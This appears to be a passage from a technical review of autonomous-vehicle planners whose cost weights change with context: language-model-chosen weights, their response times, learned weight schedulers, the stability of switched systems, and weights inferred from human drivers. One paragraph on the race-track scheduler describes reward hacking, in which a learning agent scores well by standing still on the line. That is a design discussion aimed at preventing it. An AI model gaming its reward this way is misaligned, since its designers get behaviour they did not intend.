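A similar collision could happen if a context detector reported the end of the merge too early. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues attribute the collision to the false statement that there was no risk, which led to weights that did not put risk first. But the risk weight was still 100, the value the engineers had chosen for safe driving. The speed weight had risen from 2.2 to 3.08, and the acceleration penalty had fallen from 0.5 to 0.3. A minimum value for the risk weight would not have caught this, because the other weights had changed.

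The fixed penalty for paths above 5% did not prevent the collision either, and the paper does not explain why. The planner may have underestimated the risk from the other vehicle until it was too late. Every sampled path may also have been above the threshold. In that case, all the paths incur the same penalty, subtracting S_min in the averaging formula cancels it, and it has no effect on the planner's choice.

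The experiment did not include a run with the engineers' own weights, so it shows only that switching worked better than two deliberately one-sided settings. A good fixed setting might have handled both phases. Once the road is clear, P is close to zero, so even a high risk weight has almost no effect. The cautious car's low speed weight of about 1.24 probably held it back. Combining the cautious risk weight of 150 with the assertive speed weight of 3.08 gives a ratio of 49 to 1, close to the engineers' 45 to 1. Nobody has reported testing that combination on this ramp.

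The system also did not detect when the merge was over. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues say that a person or a scene classifier, a program that labels the situation from sensor data, can supply the phase. They did not build a classifier, and they list automatic scene descriptions as future work. The language model only had to turn a correct description into weights, which is easier than recognising the right moment to change them.

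### LanguageMPC

The approach began with *LanguageMPC* (2023), in which Sha, Mu and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to an MPC planner. A program turns the traffic scene into text. The language model then selects which vehicles matter, predicts where they are likely to go, suggests a range of steering and acceleration, and picks weights from a prepared pool. The weights cover tracking the route, following the suggested action, smoothness and safety. Passengers can also ask for a driving style in words. The car stayed behind a slow vehicle when told to drive conservatively and overtook when told to drive aggressively.

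Sha and colleagues compared it with the same planner using fixed weights in 125 simulated scenes, 25 for each of five kinds of driving. Collisions fell from 13 to 3, and failures to arrive within 200 seconds fell from 15 to 3. The three remaining collisions were in the emergency scenes, where slow vehicles appeared suddenly ahead and the fixed-weight planner crashed eight times. The extra caution sometimes lengthened trips, and at junctions without signals the average rose from 30.7 to 42.2 seconds.

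It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the weights. In a follow-up test at those junctions, the number of collisions stayed at two when the language model only selected the relevant vehicles, and fell to zero when it only suggested actions and chose weights. But Sha and colleagues switched the actions and the weights on together, so the suggestion to slow down may account for most of the improvement.

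### Priorities that arrive late

The language model in LanguageMPC took about 2.5 seconds to respond, and the planner kept steering with the old weights in the meantime. For emergencies, Sha and colleagues added a rule-based check that skips the first stage of reasoning and brings the delay below 1.5 seconds. They acknowledge that this is still too slow for events that unfold in less than a second.

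Running the model on the vehicle removes the need for an internet connection, but the smaller computer can make the delay longer. Baumann, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models*, used a car one tenth of normal size with a Jetson Orin AGX, a compact computer for robots. One language-model stage uses about two seconds of driving data to check whether the car is following the passenger's instruction. If it is not, another stage changes the planner's weights and limits. The table compares the measured delays with the 100-millisecond cycle of the ramp-merge planner.

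| System | Response time | Planning cycles of 100 ms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LanguageMPC, ordinary driving | 2.5 s | 25 |
| LanguageMPC, emergencies | under 1.5 s | under 15 |
| Phi-3-mini on the small car's computer | 4.80 s | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B on the small car's computer | 5.52 s | 55 |
| Phi-3-mini on a desktop graphics card | 0.75 s | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B on a desktop graphics card | 0.91 s | 9 |

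These times are for compressed versions of Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, which store their parameters with fewer digits. Without compression, Qwen took 30 seconds on the small computer. If both stages take about as long as the measured response, a full adjustment would take about 11 seconds, and waiting for the passenger's agreement would add to that. The cooperative merge that Martinez-Baselga and colleagues simulated took only about 10 seconds. They give no response time for their own language model.

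In *Before Parc Fermé*, Benfenati, Azimi and colleagues (2026) worked on a later version of the same system, using smaller models that also learn from simulated driving. They removed the least useful parts of the models during that training, which raised the speed of text generation on the Jetson by up to 27%. At that rate, a 5.5-second response would take 4.3 seconds, though the gain may be smaller or larger because a trimmed model can also write longer or shorter answers. The stage that sets the planner's parameters tolerated less trimming than the stage that judges the driving.

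If a crash is one second away, new weights from LanguageMPC could arrive too late, but the planner can brake with the weights it has, as in the earlier braking example. The delay matters more when the planner needs a different trade-off to act correctly. At 15 metres per second, a car covers 83 metres in the 5.52 seconds that Qwen needs on the small computer, and by then the description in the prompt may no longer be true.

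On the ramp, switching late to cautious weights could cause a crash, whereas switching late to assertive weights would only lose some time. The car should therefore keep the cautious weights until it has confirmed that the merge is complete. Engineers could also have the language model prepare weights for foreseeable phases before the trip, so that on the road the car only has to recognise which phase it is in. The rule for choosing a switching threshold assumed that a switch takes effect at once. If the delay is long, the rule should use the probability that the context will still hold when the new weights arrive.

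Passengers' requests are better suited to a slow system, since someone who wants a smoother ride can usually wait five seconds. In simulation, the compressed Qwen model improved on the planner's default settings by an average of 47% across four instructions. It did best at matching a requested speed, but did 3% worse than the default when instructed to reduce jerkiness. Baumann and colleagues argue that the planner keeps the car safe by respecting its limits. But the language model can change some of those limits, including the maximum speed and the margin from the edge of the track, so the protection depends partly on the model's output.

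### Keeping the slow model in training

*DriveMind* and *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) use vision-language models, which handle both images and text, to shape the reward a driving policy learns from. The weights on the parts of the reward stay fixed, but the description of danger that goes into the score changes with the situation.

*DriveMind* updates its descriptions of the hazard and the ideal outcome when an overhead view of the road differs enough from all the recent ones. Writing a new pair of descriptions takes 2.98 seconds, while an ordinary step takes 9 milliseconds. *DriveMind* spreads that time over 100 steps and reports an average of 39 milliseconds per step. The new descriptions still arrive about three seconds after the scene changes, even though the average looks compatible with real-time driving. Slow changes, such as gradually thickening traffic, may never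 trigger an update because each view resembles the one before.

The trained policy completed 97% of its simulated trips without a collision. VLM-RL, an earlier system whose sentences never change, completed 93%. The difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, so it is weak evidence that updating the sentences helps. Removing the whole image-and-text reward cut the success rate to 67%, which is stronger evidence that having such a reward helps.

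Huang and colleagues point out that a vision-language model typically needs 500 to 2,000 milliseconds per answer, while a vehicle needs a command every 20 to 100. Their solution is to run the model only during training:

1. The policy drives in a simulator and stores what happened, leaving the rewards blank.
2. A fast object detector checks the stored camera images for pedestrians, cyclists, motorcycles and animals.
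3. If it finds any, a vision-language model looks at several recent frames and writes a sentence about the danger, such as a pedestrian crossing the road.
4. A separate program fills in the rewards, at about one model answer per second, while the policy continues to drive and learn.
5. After training, the engineers remove the detector and the language models, and only the policy network drives.

The danger score sets a target speed. Suppose the maximum speed is 30 kilometres per hour and the normalised safety score falls from 0.8 to 0.2 when a cyclist appears. The target then drops from 24 to 6 kilometres per hour, and a car still doing 24 keeps only 40% of the speed part of its reward. The speed part is multiplied by scores for lane position, heading and stability, so good lane-keeping cannot make up for a speed score of zero. Driving conditions therefore affect the reward through the danger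 score, much as Abouelazm and colleagues suggested for target speeds in bad weather.

The detector saves time and also improves the success rate. In a single training run without it, the vision-language model assessed every frame, and the success rate fell from 57% to 30%. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to false warnings about empty roads and to rewards that arrived too late to be useful.

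DriveVLM-RL's 57% success rate comes from new routes in the training town, with pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles that the *DriveMind* tests did not have. In the same tests, VLM-RL succeeded 40% of the time. It had half as many collisions as DriveVLM-RL, but their average speed was 10 kilometres per hour, compared with 1.75 for DriveVLM-RL. In four unfamiliar towns, DriveVLM-RL's collisions were still the slowest, but its success rate averaged only 5.8%, below the 14.3% of ChatScene-PPO, which uses a conventional hand-written reward. The simulator also gave DriveVLM-RL's policy a perfectly labelled overhead map, which a car on a real road would have to build from its own sensors.

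Removing the language model eliminates its delay on the road, but the car can no longer accept requests in words. The finished policy receives only the overhead map, the car's speed and controls, and the next stretch of the route, so a passenger cannot tell it that they feel dizzy or are running late.

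## A race track where a trained scheduler chooses the weights

A language model running on a car's own computer takes several seconds to produce new weights. Switching can be much faster if engineers prepare the weights beforehand and a small neural network only chooses among them. Zarrouki, Spanakakis and Betz (2024) built such a scheduler for an MPC planner in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle*.

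They tested it in simulation with a full-size Volkswagen T7, limited to 37.5 metres per second (135 kilometres per hour). The car follows a racing line that gives a position and a speed for every point on the track. The track is empty, and the car's two objectives are to stay close to the line and to the planned speed. The weights therefore balance position errors of centimetres against speed errors of fractions of a metre per second, rather than harm to people against delay.

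### Preparing the catalogue

The planner's cost function has weights on errors in position, heading and speed, and on jerk and steering rate. Two further numbers set the penalty for exceeding the planner's limits. Before the car drives, a program searches for good combinations of all seven numbers by Bayesian optimisation, a method that uses the results of past trials to choose the next one:

1. The program simulates 50 random combinations. It records the largest distance from the line and the typical speed error, separately for straights and bends.
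2. It fits a statistical model that predicts both errors for untried combinations, along with the probability that a combination is acceptable.
3. It tries the combinations most likely to improve the Pareto front, which is the set of combinations that no other combination dominates. It then updates the model and repeats this for 400 iterations.
4. It thins out the front, keeping the best combination for each objective and one representative of each cluster of similar ones.

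An acceptable combination must stay within the planner's limits and keep the car within a maximum distance of the line on the whole track. If a combination fails in the bends, the program also rejects it for the straights. The final catalogue has 26 settings. Settings 0 to 10 suit straights, 11 to 14 are compromises, and 15 to 25 suit bends.

### Choosing a setting every 1.6 seconds

Every 1.6 seconds, the scheduler receives the car's speed, its recent errors, and the planned speed and turning rate for the next 3.04 seconds. It outputs the number of a weight setting, which the planner uses until the next choice. At top speed, the car covers 60 metres between choices and the plan the scheduler receives extends 114 metres ahead, so the scheduler can change the weights before a bend begins.

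Zarrouki and colleagues trained the scheduler by reinforcement learning for about three hours on simulated versions of two real circuits, Monteblanco and Modena. The reward for each interval is

R = exp(−e_lat²/(2 × 0.1²) − e_speed²/(2 × 0.5²))

where e_lat is the distance from the line in metres and e_speed is the speed error in metres per second, both as root mean squares over the interval. Perfect tracking earns 1. Errors of 0.1 metres and 0.5 metres per second earn 0.37.

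The formula is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent scores well in a way its designers did not intend. For example, an agent that learns to minimise lateral error can stand still on the line, where the error is zero. The published rewards that ranked a crash above staying parked had the opposite flaw. The new formula multiplies the scores for position and speed, so a perfect position cannot make up for a very bad speed.

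The formula alone would not rule out standing still, because the calculation caps the speed error at 1 metre per second. A car parked exactly on the line would still earn 0.14 per interval, as much as a car travelling at the correct speed 0.2 metres off the line and far more than the 0.01 it would earn at 0.3 metres. But the scheduler cannot choose to park, because every setting in the catalogue drives the car round the track.

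### Better than any fixed setting

Before training, the scheduler's network chooses weights arbitrarily. The car still drove about as well as it did with weights from a human expert or a compromise setting from the catalogue.

Training improved on this. Of the fixed settings on Monteblanco, one had the smallest lateral errors but the largest speed errors, and another had the reverse. The trained scheduler roughly matched the better of the two on each type of error and had a better overall trade-off than any single setting on the front. The paper plots these errors but doesn't give their values.

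The result held at the Las Vegas Motor Speedway, which Zarrouki and colleagues had not used for the search or for training. Further training there slightly reduced the lateral error and slightly increased the speed error. A scheduler trained only at Las Vegas did a little better.

An invented example shows how switching can beat every fixed setting. Suppose half of a lap is straight and half is bends. Each cell gives the average lateral and speed errors.

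| Weights | Straights | Bends | Whole lap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed setting throughout | 5 cm, 0.2 m/s | 25 cm, 0.4 m/s | 15 cm, 0.30 m/s |
| Line setting throughout | 7 cm, 0.6 m/s | 9 cm, 0.3 m/s | 8 cm, 0.45 m/s |
| Speed setting on straights, line setting in bends | 5 cm, 0.2 m/s | 9 cm, 0.3 m/s | 7 cm, 0.25 m/s |

Over the whole lap, switching dominates both fixed settings, although neither of them dominates the other. This is possible because the front contains only fixed settings.

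The designers' priorities never change in this system, since the reward gives a centimetre the same value everywhere on the track, and likewise a metre per second. Different planner weights help because the planner looks only three seconds ahead and uses a simplified model of the car. With a perfect model and a plan for the whole lap, it could minimise one fixed cost. Switching the weights therefore compensates for the planner's limits, much as doubling the safety weight at night compensated for a poor risk estimate in the merging example. It is not evidence that people want different trade-offs in different places.

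The comparison may also favor the scheduler. The search selected settings by their largest lateral error on one type of section, but the comparison with the front uses root-mean-square errors over the lap, which are close to what the scheduler learned to reduce. A fixed setting tuned for those errors might have come closer to the scheduler's results.

### Safe settings in an unsafe order

Zarrouki and colleagues write that even an untrained scheduler "guarantees" safe performance, because every setting in the catalogue is safe. But the search tested each setting on its own, and settings that are safe alone can be unsafe in combination.

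Take two invented settings that correct a car's lateral error and heading error in steps:

A: new lateral error = 2 × old heading error; new heading error = 0

B: new lateral error = 0; new heading error = 2 × old lateral error

The table starts with both errors at 1 and gives the lateral error first.

| Step | A throughout | B throughout | A and B in turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
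| 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 8, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 16 |

Either setting alone removes both errors in two steps. But when the car alternates between them, each setting doubles the error the other just created.

Real controllers are less crude than the one in the example, but they can have the same problem. *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, 2007) explains that switching between stable systems can make the whole system unstable, but not if the switches are far enough apart. The usual remedy is therefore a minimum time between switches, called a dwell time. In the example, two steps are enough. For linear systems, engineers can do without a dwell time only if they can find a single measure of error that keeps falling under every setting.

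Müller and Allgöwer (2011), in *Model predictive control of switched nonlinear systems under average dwell-time*, calculated a sufficient time for MPC. Their measure of error is the lowest cost the planner can achieve from the car's current state. Suppose that this cost shrinks at a rate λ between switches and rises by a factor of at most μ at each switch. The errors then die out if the average time between switches is longer than

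ln μ / λ

If λ is 0.5 per second, the cost falls to 45% of its value in 1.6 seconds. A switch that then doubles the cost brings it back to 90%, so the errors still shrink over time. A switch that triples the cost brings it to 135%, and the average wait between switches would have to be at least 2.2 seconds for the theorem to guarantee stability. The car may still be stable with a shorter wait.

*Improving performance in model predictive control* (Müller and Allgöwer, 2013) applies average dwell time to a planner that switches between cost functions. Changing the weights is such a switch. If no weight more than triples, the cost function's value for the same plan at most triples, so μ is at most 3.

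The 1.6-second schedule does impose a minimum time between switches, but Zarrouki and colleagues give no values for μ or λ that would show it is long enough. Their evidence of safety comes from test runs. A 110-second run has 68 opportunities to switch, while a catalogue of 26 settings allows 650 different switches from one setting to another, and the untrained network used only part of the catalogue. The runs show that the switches it made were harmless, but they don't guarantee that switching in any order would be safe.

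The catalogue has drawbacks too. It includes the penalties for exceeding the planner's limits, so the scheduler also changes how strictly the planner keeps to them. Zarrouki and colleagues add that changing the planner's model of the car requires new weights. A heavy load or a wet road might therefore require a new catalogue.

Switching can also leave a planner with no plan that meets its constraints, because one controller may be unable to handle a state that another can. Hernandez Vicente and Trodden (2019), in *Switching tube-based MPC*, calculate how long the system must stay in each mode to prevent both this and instability. *Variable-Horizon Model Predictive Control for Switched Systems* (2026) reports shorter minimum times. In one comparison, an earlier method required two to seven steps for the same subsystem, depending on the stage of the prediction, while the new method required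 two at every stage.

A strict minimum time between switches can delay the response to an emergency. If something happens just after the scheduler has chosen, the car keeps the old weights for up to 1.6 seconds, or 60 metres at top speed. Müller and Allgöwer's condition is more flexible because it constrains the average time between switches, which allows a limited number of quick ones. Engineers could also let an emergency setting take over immediately and enforce the wait only before the car leaves it. *On Controller Initialization in multivariable Switching* describes another option, which is to choose each controller's starting state so that the handover is smoother, and to add a mild constraint that preserves stability when switches are frequent.

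### Weights that change fifty times a second

In September 2026, the group published a successor that does not use a catalogue. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC*, Zarrouki, Thobani and colleagues (2026) let the network set seven weights directly every 0.02 seconds, each between an upper and a lower bound. They simulated two full-size race cars, one at Monza and one at Yas Marina, at speeds above 80 metres per second. They deliberately made the simulator more detailed than the planner's model, so the planner's predictions were slightly wrong.

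Ordinary reinforcement learning finds good weights only by driving with them. The new method also uses the planner's solver, the program that finds the lowest-cost plan, to calculate how the plan would change if each weight changed slightly. This gives a direction in which to adjust the weights, but the direction can be wrong because it relies on the planner's simplified model. In one of the four versions, training takes larger steps when this direction agrees with the results of driving and smaller steps when they conflict. This version reached ordinary reinforcement learning's best average score with 60% fewer samples at Monza and 70.6% fewer at Yas Marina.

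The table gives its driving results at Monza over 120 seconds.

| Weights | Average lateral error | Largest lateral error | Average speed error | Largest jerk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed by a human expert | 0.167 m | 1.50 m | 0.40 m/s | 16.2 m/s³ |
| Varying, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.035 m | 0.38 m | 0.14 m/s | 26.6 m/s³ |
| Varying, with solver guidance | 0.034 m | 0.33 m | 0.15 m/s | 42.6 m/s³ |

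Solver guidance mostly saved training time, since ordinary reinforcement learning tracked the line almost as well. Both schedulers had about 80% less average lateral error than the expert's fixed setting, but with solver guidance the largest jerk was 2.6 times the expert's. That might not matter in a race car, but passengers would notice it. The comparison included no other fixed settings, so it does not show how close the best one could have come to the schedulers. The 2024 study is better evidence on that point because it included a whole front of fixed settings.

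The schedulers also worked on Laguna Seca and Suzuka, two tracks they had not trained on. There the four guided versions had total penalties 1% to 14% lower than ordinary reinforcement learning, based on one training run each.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the scheduler adjusted several of its seven weights together. The speed weight rose as the lateral weight fell (a correlation of −0.97) and as the jerk weight rose (0.98), so much of the policy amounted to a single adjustment.

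When Zarrouki and colleagues trained the version in the table without information about upcoming speeds and bends, its total penalty doubled from 33 to 66. Without its record of recent errors, the penalty rose to 74. A racing line gives the upcoming speeds and bends without error, but a planned route doesn't include an ambulance or a child running into the road. In traffic, a scheduler would therefore depend on a context detector, which these experiments did not need.

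The bounds keep every weight positive, which makes each planning problem easier to solve reliably. They do not limit how fast the weights change. The score does not penalize rapid changes either, although the paper mentions that designers could add such a penalty. With the same invented λ of 0.5 per second, Müller and Allgöwer's condition would allow jumps of only about 1% every 0.02 seconds. The learned schedulers have driven only in simulation. When the same planners drove real race cars at Yas Marina and Modena in 2025, hand-written rules set the weights.

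### Slower bends and heavier weights

Improvements credited to weight changes can have another cause. *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Ground Vehicles* (Gadgil and Tomar, 2026) reviews MPC planners that adapt while driving and adds a demonstration in the CARLA simulator. The adaptive planner in the demonstration cut the average path deviation from 0.81 to 0.60 metres and the largest from 3.24 to 1.57 metres. It raised the lateral weight in bends but also lowered the target speed before bends and slopes.

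The formulas suggest that the lower speed contributed more than the changed weights. For a bend with a radius of 50 metres, the lateral weight rises by 30%, from 25 to 32.5. The heading weight is meant to rise too, but it stays at 40 because its starting value is also its upper limit. The target speed falls to at most 17.3 metres per second. The fixed planner's target is about 25, which would require a sideways acceleration of 12.5 metres per second squared, more than ordinary tyres can provide on a level road. No run in the demonstration changed only the weights or only the speed.

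Gadgil and Tomar smooth their weight changes instead of imposing a minimum time. Every tenth of a second, each weight moves a fifth of the remaining distance to its new value, so it covers 89% of the full distance in one second. This avoids sudden jolts. But a threefold increase still needs the same total time under Müller and Allgöwer's condition, because the logarithms of many small rises add up to the logarithm of one large rise.

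Most of the weight-adapting planners in the review respond to speed, curvature or road friction, but two of the other systems it covers respond to traffic. Yacoub and colleagues built a planner with separate modes for holding a speed, keeping a distance from the car ahead and emergency braking, and tested it on a real passenger car. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to adjust an MPC planner's weights according to the estimated risk of the traffic scene.

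## Weights learned from human drivers for each situation

The race-track schedulers learned from a score that engineers had written. Engineers can instead record human drivers and infer the weights under which the recorded driving scores highest, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Doing this separately for bends, junctions and open road gives a different set of weights for each. A group at Volkswagen and the Technical University of Darmstadt developed this idea in three successive systems.

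### From recorded driving to weights

A recording fits many different sets of weights. If every weight were zero, for example, all plans would cost the same and anything the driver did would count as optimal. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which all three systems use, narrows the choice by assuming that drivers usually, but not always, prefer cheaper plans. The probability that the driver chooses plan i is

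P(i) = exp(−w · fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−w · fⱼ)

Here fᵢ lists the plan's scores, such as seconds of delay and units of discomfort, w lists the weights, and the sum runs over all the candidate plans. Among the probability distributions that match the driver's average scores, this one has the highest entropy, which means it adds the fewest assumptions beyond those averages.

The program searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose a car can take a bend at full speed, with no delay and 4 units of discomfort, or slow down, with 2 seconds of delay and 1 unit of discomfort. If both weights are 1, the weighted totals are 4 for full speed and 3 for slowing down, and the formula gives slowing down a probability of 73%. The recorded driver slowed down. The formula predicts an average of 1.81 units of discomfort, more than the driver's 1, so the program raises the discomfort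 weight. It predicts an average delay of 1.46 seconds, less than the driver's 2, so the program lowers the delay weight. If the program moves each weight by half the gap, the discomfort weight becomes 1.40 and the delay weight 0.73, and the probability of slowing down rises to 94%.

With only this one recording, the program would never finish, because increasing the discomfort weight would always make the driver's choice slightly more probable. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) uses the same formula but penalizes large weights and doesn't allow negative ones. Larger weights mean that the driver picks the best-scoring plan more reliably.

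### Separate weights for bends and straights

*Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) fitted the 12 weights of an MPC planner to recordings of a human driver in a prototype car. The recordings were made in static surroundings with object recognition switched off, so the weights cover features such as speed, jerk and distance from the kerb, but not other road users. In each cycle the planner generates about 4,000 plans, and the one closest to the path the human drove counts as the human's choice.

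They fitted one set of weights to straight roads and another to curvy roads, and compared both with a single set that an expert had tuned for general driving. When the fitting started from the expert's weights, the average distance between the planner's best plan and the human's drive fell by 22% on straight roads but only 4% on curvy ones. When it started from random weights, the distance fell by 73% on straight roads and 43% on curvy ones.

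Each learned set of weights was for one kind of road, but the expert's weights had to suit both. No set was learned for both kinds together, so the comparison cannot show how much of the 22% came from learning the weights and how much from tailoring them to one kind of road. The tests also put the car back on the human's recorded path after every planning cycle, so small errors could not build up as they would on a real drive.

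### New weights in every planning cycle

To use separate weights for each type of road, engineers must list the types beforehand and build a context detector to recognise them. Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019), in *Driving Style Encoder*, replaced both with a neural network. It receives the scores, steering and acceleration of every plan in the current cycle and outputs 15 weights for the next cycle. The network is not given the type of road, so it must infer from the available plans that the car is in a bend, for example.

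The group recorded three drives around the same streets in central Hamburg, again ignoring moving traffic, and divided the recordings into four situations. They compared the network with two alternatives on separate test stretches. The first used weights fitted to each situation, with the situation known in advance. The second used a clustering method that groups the recordings automatically and mixes the groups' weights while driving. The table shows how close the network's plans came to the human's drive.

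| Situation | Compared with clustering | Compared with weights fitted to that situation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharp bends | 21% closer | About equal |
| Stopping, starting and turning at lights | 21% closer | About equal |
| Stopping and starting at lights | About equal | 13% closer |
| Following the lane | Further away | Further away |

Of the four tasks, the network did worst at following the lane, the most ordinary one. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that its constantly varying weights may do worse than simpler methods in such situations. They did not test an expert's weights this time. A single set of weights learned for all four situations did worst in training. It cut the expected distance to the human's drive by 60%, compared with 78% for the network, though the two started from different distances.

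Different fitted weights do not prove that the driver's priorities changed. In the paper's example, people keep to the centre of the lane on a straight but stray from it in a bend. A driver with constant priorities might do the same, because cutting a corner reduces sideways acceleration, while leaving the centre on a straight gains nothing. If the driver also wants a better view round the bend and the planner has no score for that, the fitting program will adjust the other weights to compensate.

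### Keeping to a manoeuvre while the weights change

A lane change takes several seconds, and the network may issue more than a dozen sets of weights in that time. If one set favours overtaking and the next favours staying in lane, the car may move out, drift back and start again, even though each plan was the best one under the weights at that moment. Rosbach, Li and colleagues (2020) warn in *Planning on the fast lane* that continual switching can make behaviour inconsistent in this way over a longer horizon. This differs from the instability that switching can cause on a race track, where tracking errors grow, because the car may fail to complete the lane change even if it follows every plan perfectly.

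*Driving Style Encoder* had averaged the weights over recent cycles, which smooths them but slows the response when the task really does change. The 2020 system uses two networks with attention, a technique that lets a network learn which of its inputs matter most:

1. The first network examines about 2,500 plans in each cycle, concentrates on those that resemble the demonstrated driving, and condenses them into a short description of the situation. It also proposes a set of weights.
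2. The second network reads the descriptions from the last ten cycles and gives each of the ten proposals a share. The shares add up to 1, and the planner uses the resulting average.

Suppose the weight on progress has been 2 for some time and the newest proposal is 10. A plain average over ten cycles gives 2.8. If the second network detects a new task and gives the newest proposal a share of 0.9, the weight jumps to 9.2. If the proposals alternate between 2 and 10 in the middle of a lane change, equal shares keep the weight at 6. Ten cycles cover about two seconds, since an hour of driving produced roughly 17,000 cycles.

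The group trained and tested the system on a simulated oval with several lanes, stop signs, and up to 15 other vehicles travelling at 25 to 35 kilometres per hour. The car's target speed was 70 kilometres per hour, so it had to overtake constantly. The hour of demonstrations came from a planner that experts had tuned by hand, not from people, so the results measure how closely the system copies expert tuning and cannot show that it is better than expert tuning.

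| Method | Trainable parameters | Distance from the demonstration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed set of weights | 15 | 0.116 |
| *Driving Style Encoder* network, plain average over ten cycles | 22.6 million | 0.088 |
| Attention over ten cycles | 4.55 million | 0.086 |
| Attention, with extra training to focus on plans near the demonstration | 4.55 million | 0.081 |

Most of the gain over fixed weights came from predicting the weights, with or without attention. Attention reduced the distance to the demonstration by a further 2%, or 8% with the extra training, and needed far fewer parameters. But this distance does not measure consistency, because each plan can lie close to the demonstration while the car still switches back and forth between two manoeuvres. Rosbach and colleagues note that testing consistency requires letting the car drive on its own plans. They show such driving only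 in a video and give no count of abandoned lane changes.

### Rewards for each scene since 2025

Some newer methods also learn a separate objective function for each scenario. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes methods that switch between such functions to predict what other drivers will do. *HAD-Gen* (2025), which generates traffic scenarios for simulators, fits maximum-entropy weights and grades driving by risk, using time to collision (TTC) and the gap to the vehicle ahead.

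Other systems account for the scene through parts other than the weights. *Inverse RL Scene Dynamics Learning for Nonlinear Predictive Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) learns a model of the changing scene from a human driver's recordings and combines it with the planner's model of the car. In *IRL-VLA* (2025), Jiang, Heng and colleagues train a network to predict eight of NAVSIM's scores, including collisions, progress and comfort, from camera images and a proposed path. The predicted scores depend on the scene, but the network combines them using the benchmark's fixed weights. It learns from scores computed with NAVSIM's rules, so human preferences enter only indirectly, through the recorded paths.

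Jiang and colleagues then used this reward to train a driving policy that had first learned by imitation. Its progress score rose from 83.9 to 96.2, but its score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 98.3 to 96.9 and one of its two comfort scores fell from 76.0 to 72.4. The overall score rose only from 74.4 to 74.9. Even a reward that reflects every scene in detail can trade safety for progress in ways passengers might not want.

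### How people drive at night and in bad weather

Learning separate weights for night or snow makes sense only if people drive differently in those conditions, for reasons that a car should share. The evidence on speed at night is mixed. Jägerbrand and Sjöbergh (2016) analysed 59.5 million passing cars at 25 places in Sweden and found no significant difference in speed between daylight and darkness after correcting for multiple tests. *Blind haste* (de Bellis, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues, 2018) reports that speeding in Zurich became slightly more common as the light faded, based on 1.2 million vehicle movements recorded by hidden speed detectors. The link was mostly not significant between 11 pm and 7 am.

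Following distance may change more than speed at night. Llorca, Moreno and colleagues tracked 316 vehicles in *Daytime and Nighttime Following Behavior on Monitored Two-Lane Rural Road* (2014). Speeds on a clear road were the same day and night. By the end of a no-overtaking stretch, up to 15% of following drivers were less than a second behind the vehicle ahead in daylight, but half as many were at night. Drivers also overtook less often at night.

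There is less data on braking. In the simulator experiment in *Yellow light decision based on driving style*, 59% of drivers went through a yellow light at night, compared with 28% by day. *Visual Function and Driving Performance Under Different Lighting Conditions in Older Drivers* reports that 18 older drivers took 1.21 seconds to react at night and 1.07 seconds by day, but did not drive significantly slower at night. Both experiments were small, and neither measured how hard people brake in ordinary traffic.

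In snow, average speeds fall by 15% to 30% and the gap to the vehicle ahead grows from 1.5–2.0 seconds to 2.5–4.0, according to *Parameter calibration method for car-following models under snowy weather conditions*. The friction coefficient falls much further, from 0.7–0.8 to 0.1–0.3. If it drops from 0.8 to 0.2, a car needs four times the distance to brake from the same speed, and a driver who slows by 30% still needs almost twice as far as on a dry road. *A hybrid car-following behavior prediction framework for snowy weather* cites crash rates four to eight times as high on snowy roads.

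Some drivers follow the vehicle ahead more closely in fog. *Examining the effect of adverse weather on road transportation* cites a study in which following distances were 19% shorter in light fog and 33% shorter in dense fog. *Why do drivers maintain short headways in fog?* (Saffarian, Happee and de Winter, 2012) describes the reasons as poorly understood. The Dutch road safety institute SWOV suggests that some drivers want to keep the vehicle ahead in sight as a reference point. It also notes that other studies found longer distances in fog, and that there seem to be few recent studies of weather and driving behaviour.

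### Changed priorities or changed risk

Almost all of this behaviour could come from drivers whose priorities never change. Engström, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, simulated a driver passing a parked bus at 10 metres per second. The simulated driver slowed down until it could see behind the bus when its estimated chance of a hidden pedestrian was 20%, and kept its speed when the estimate was zero. Its preferences for speed, comfort and avoiding conflict were the same both times. Inverse reinforcement learning that assumed equal beliefs in both cases would wrongly assign a lower weight to safety in the second. The simulation shows that a change in beliefs is enough to change behaviour, but not that real drivers work this way.

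*Heavy Vehicle Following Behavior* (Hjelkrem, 2016) analyses about 68,000 cases of one vehicle following another in Norway. It measures the risk a driver chooses with an index, calculated as speed times vehicle weight divided by the time gap to the vehicle ahead. For example, a car that slows from 80 to 72 kilometres per hour and widens its gap from 2 to 3 seconds lowers its index by 40%. The index was lowest for cars on snow-covered roads in moderate rain or light snow. Hjelkrem interprets the lower index as a sign that drivers perceived more risk, but this assumes that they always aim for the same level of risk. The index would also fall if drivers became more anxious to avoid a crash.

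The extra crashes in snow also don't prove that drivers misjudge the danger or value safety less. Suppose a driver chooses the speed v that minimises a/v + b × v² for each kilometre, where the first term represents travel time and the second represents expected collisions. The best speed is the cube root of a/(2b). If snow makes b four times as large, the best speed falls by 37%, but the collision term still rises by 59%. A well-informed driver with constant priorities would therefore slow down a lot and still crash more often.

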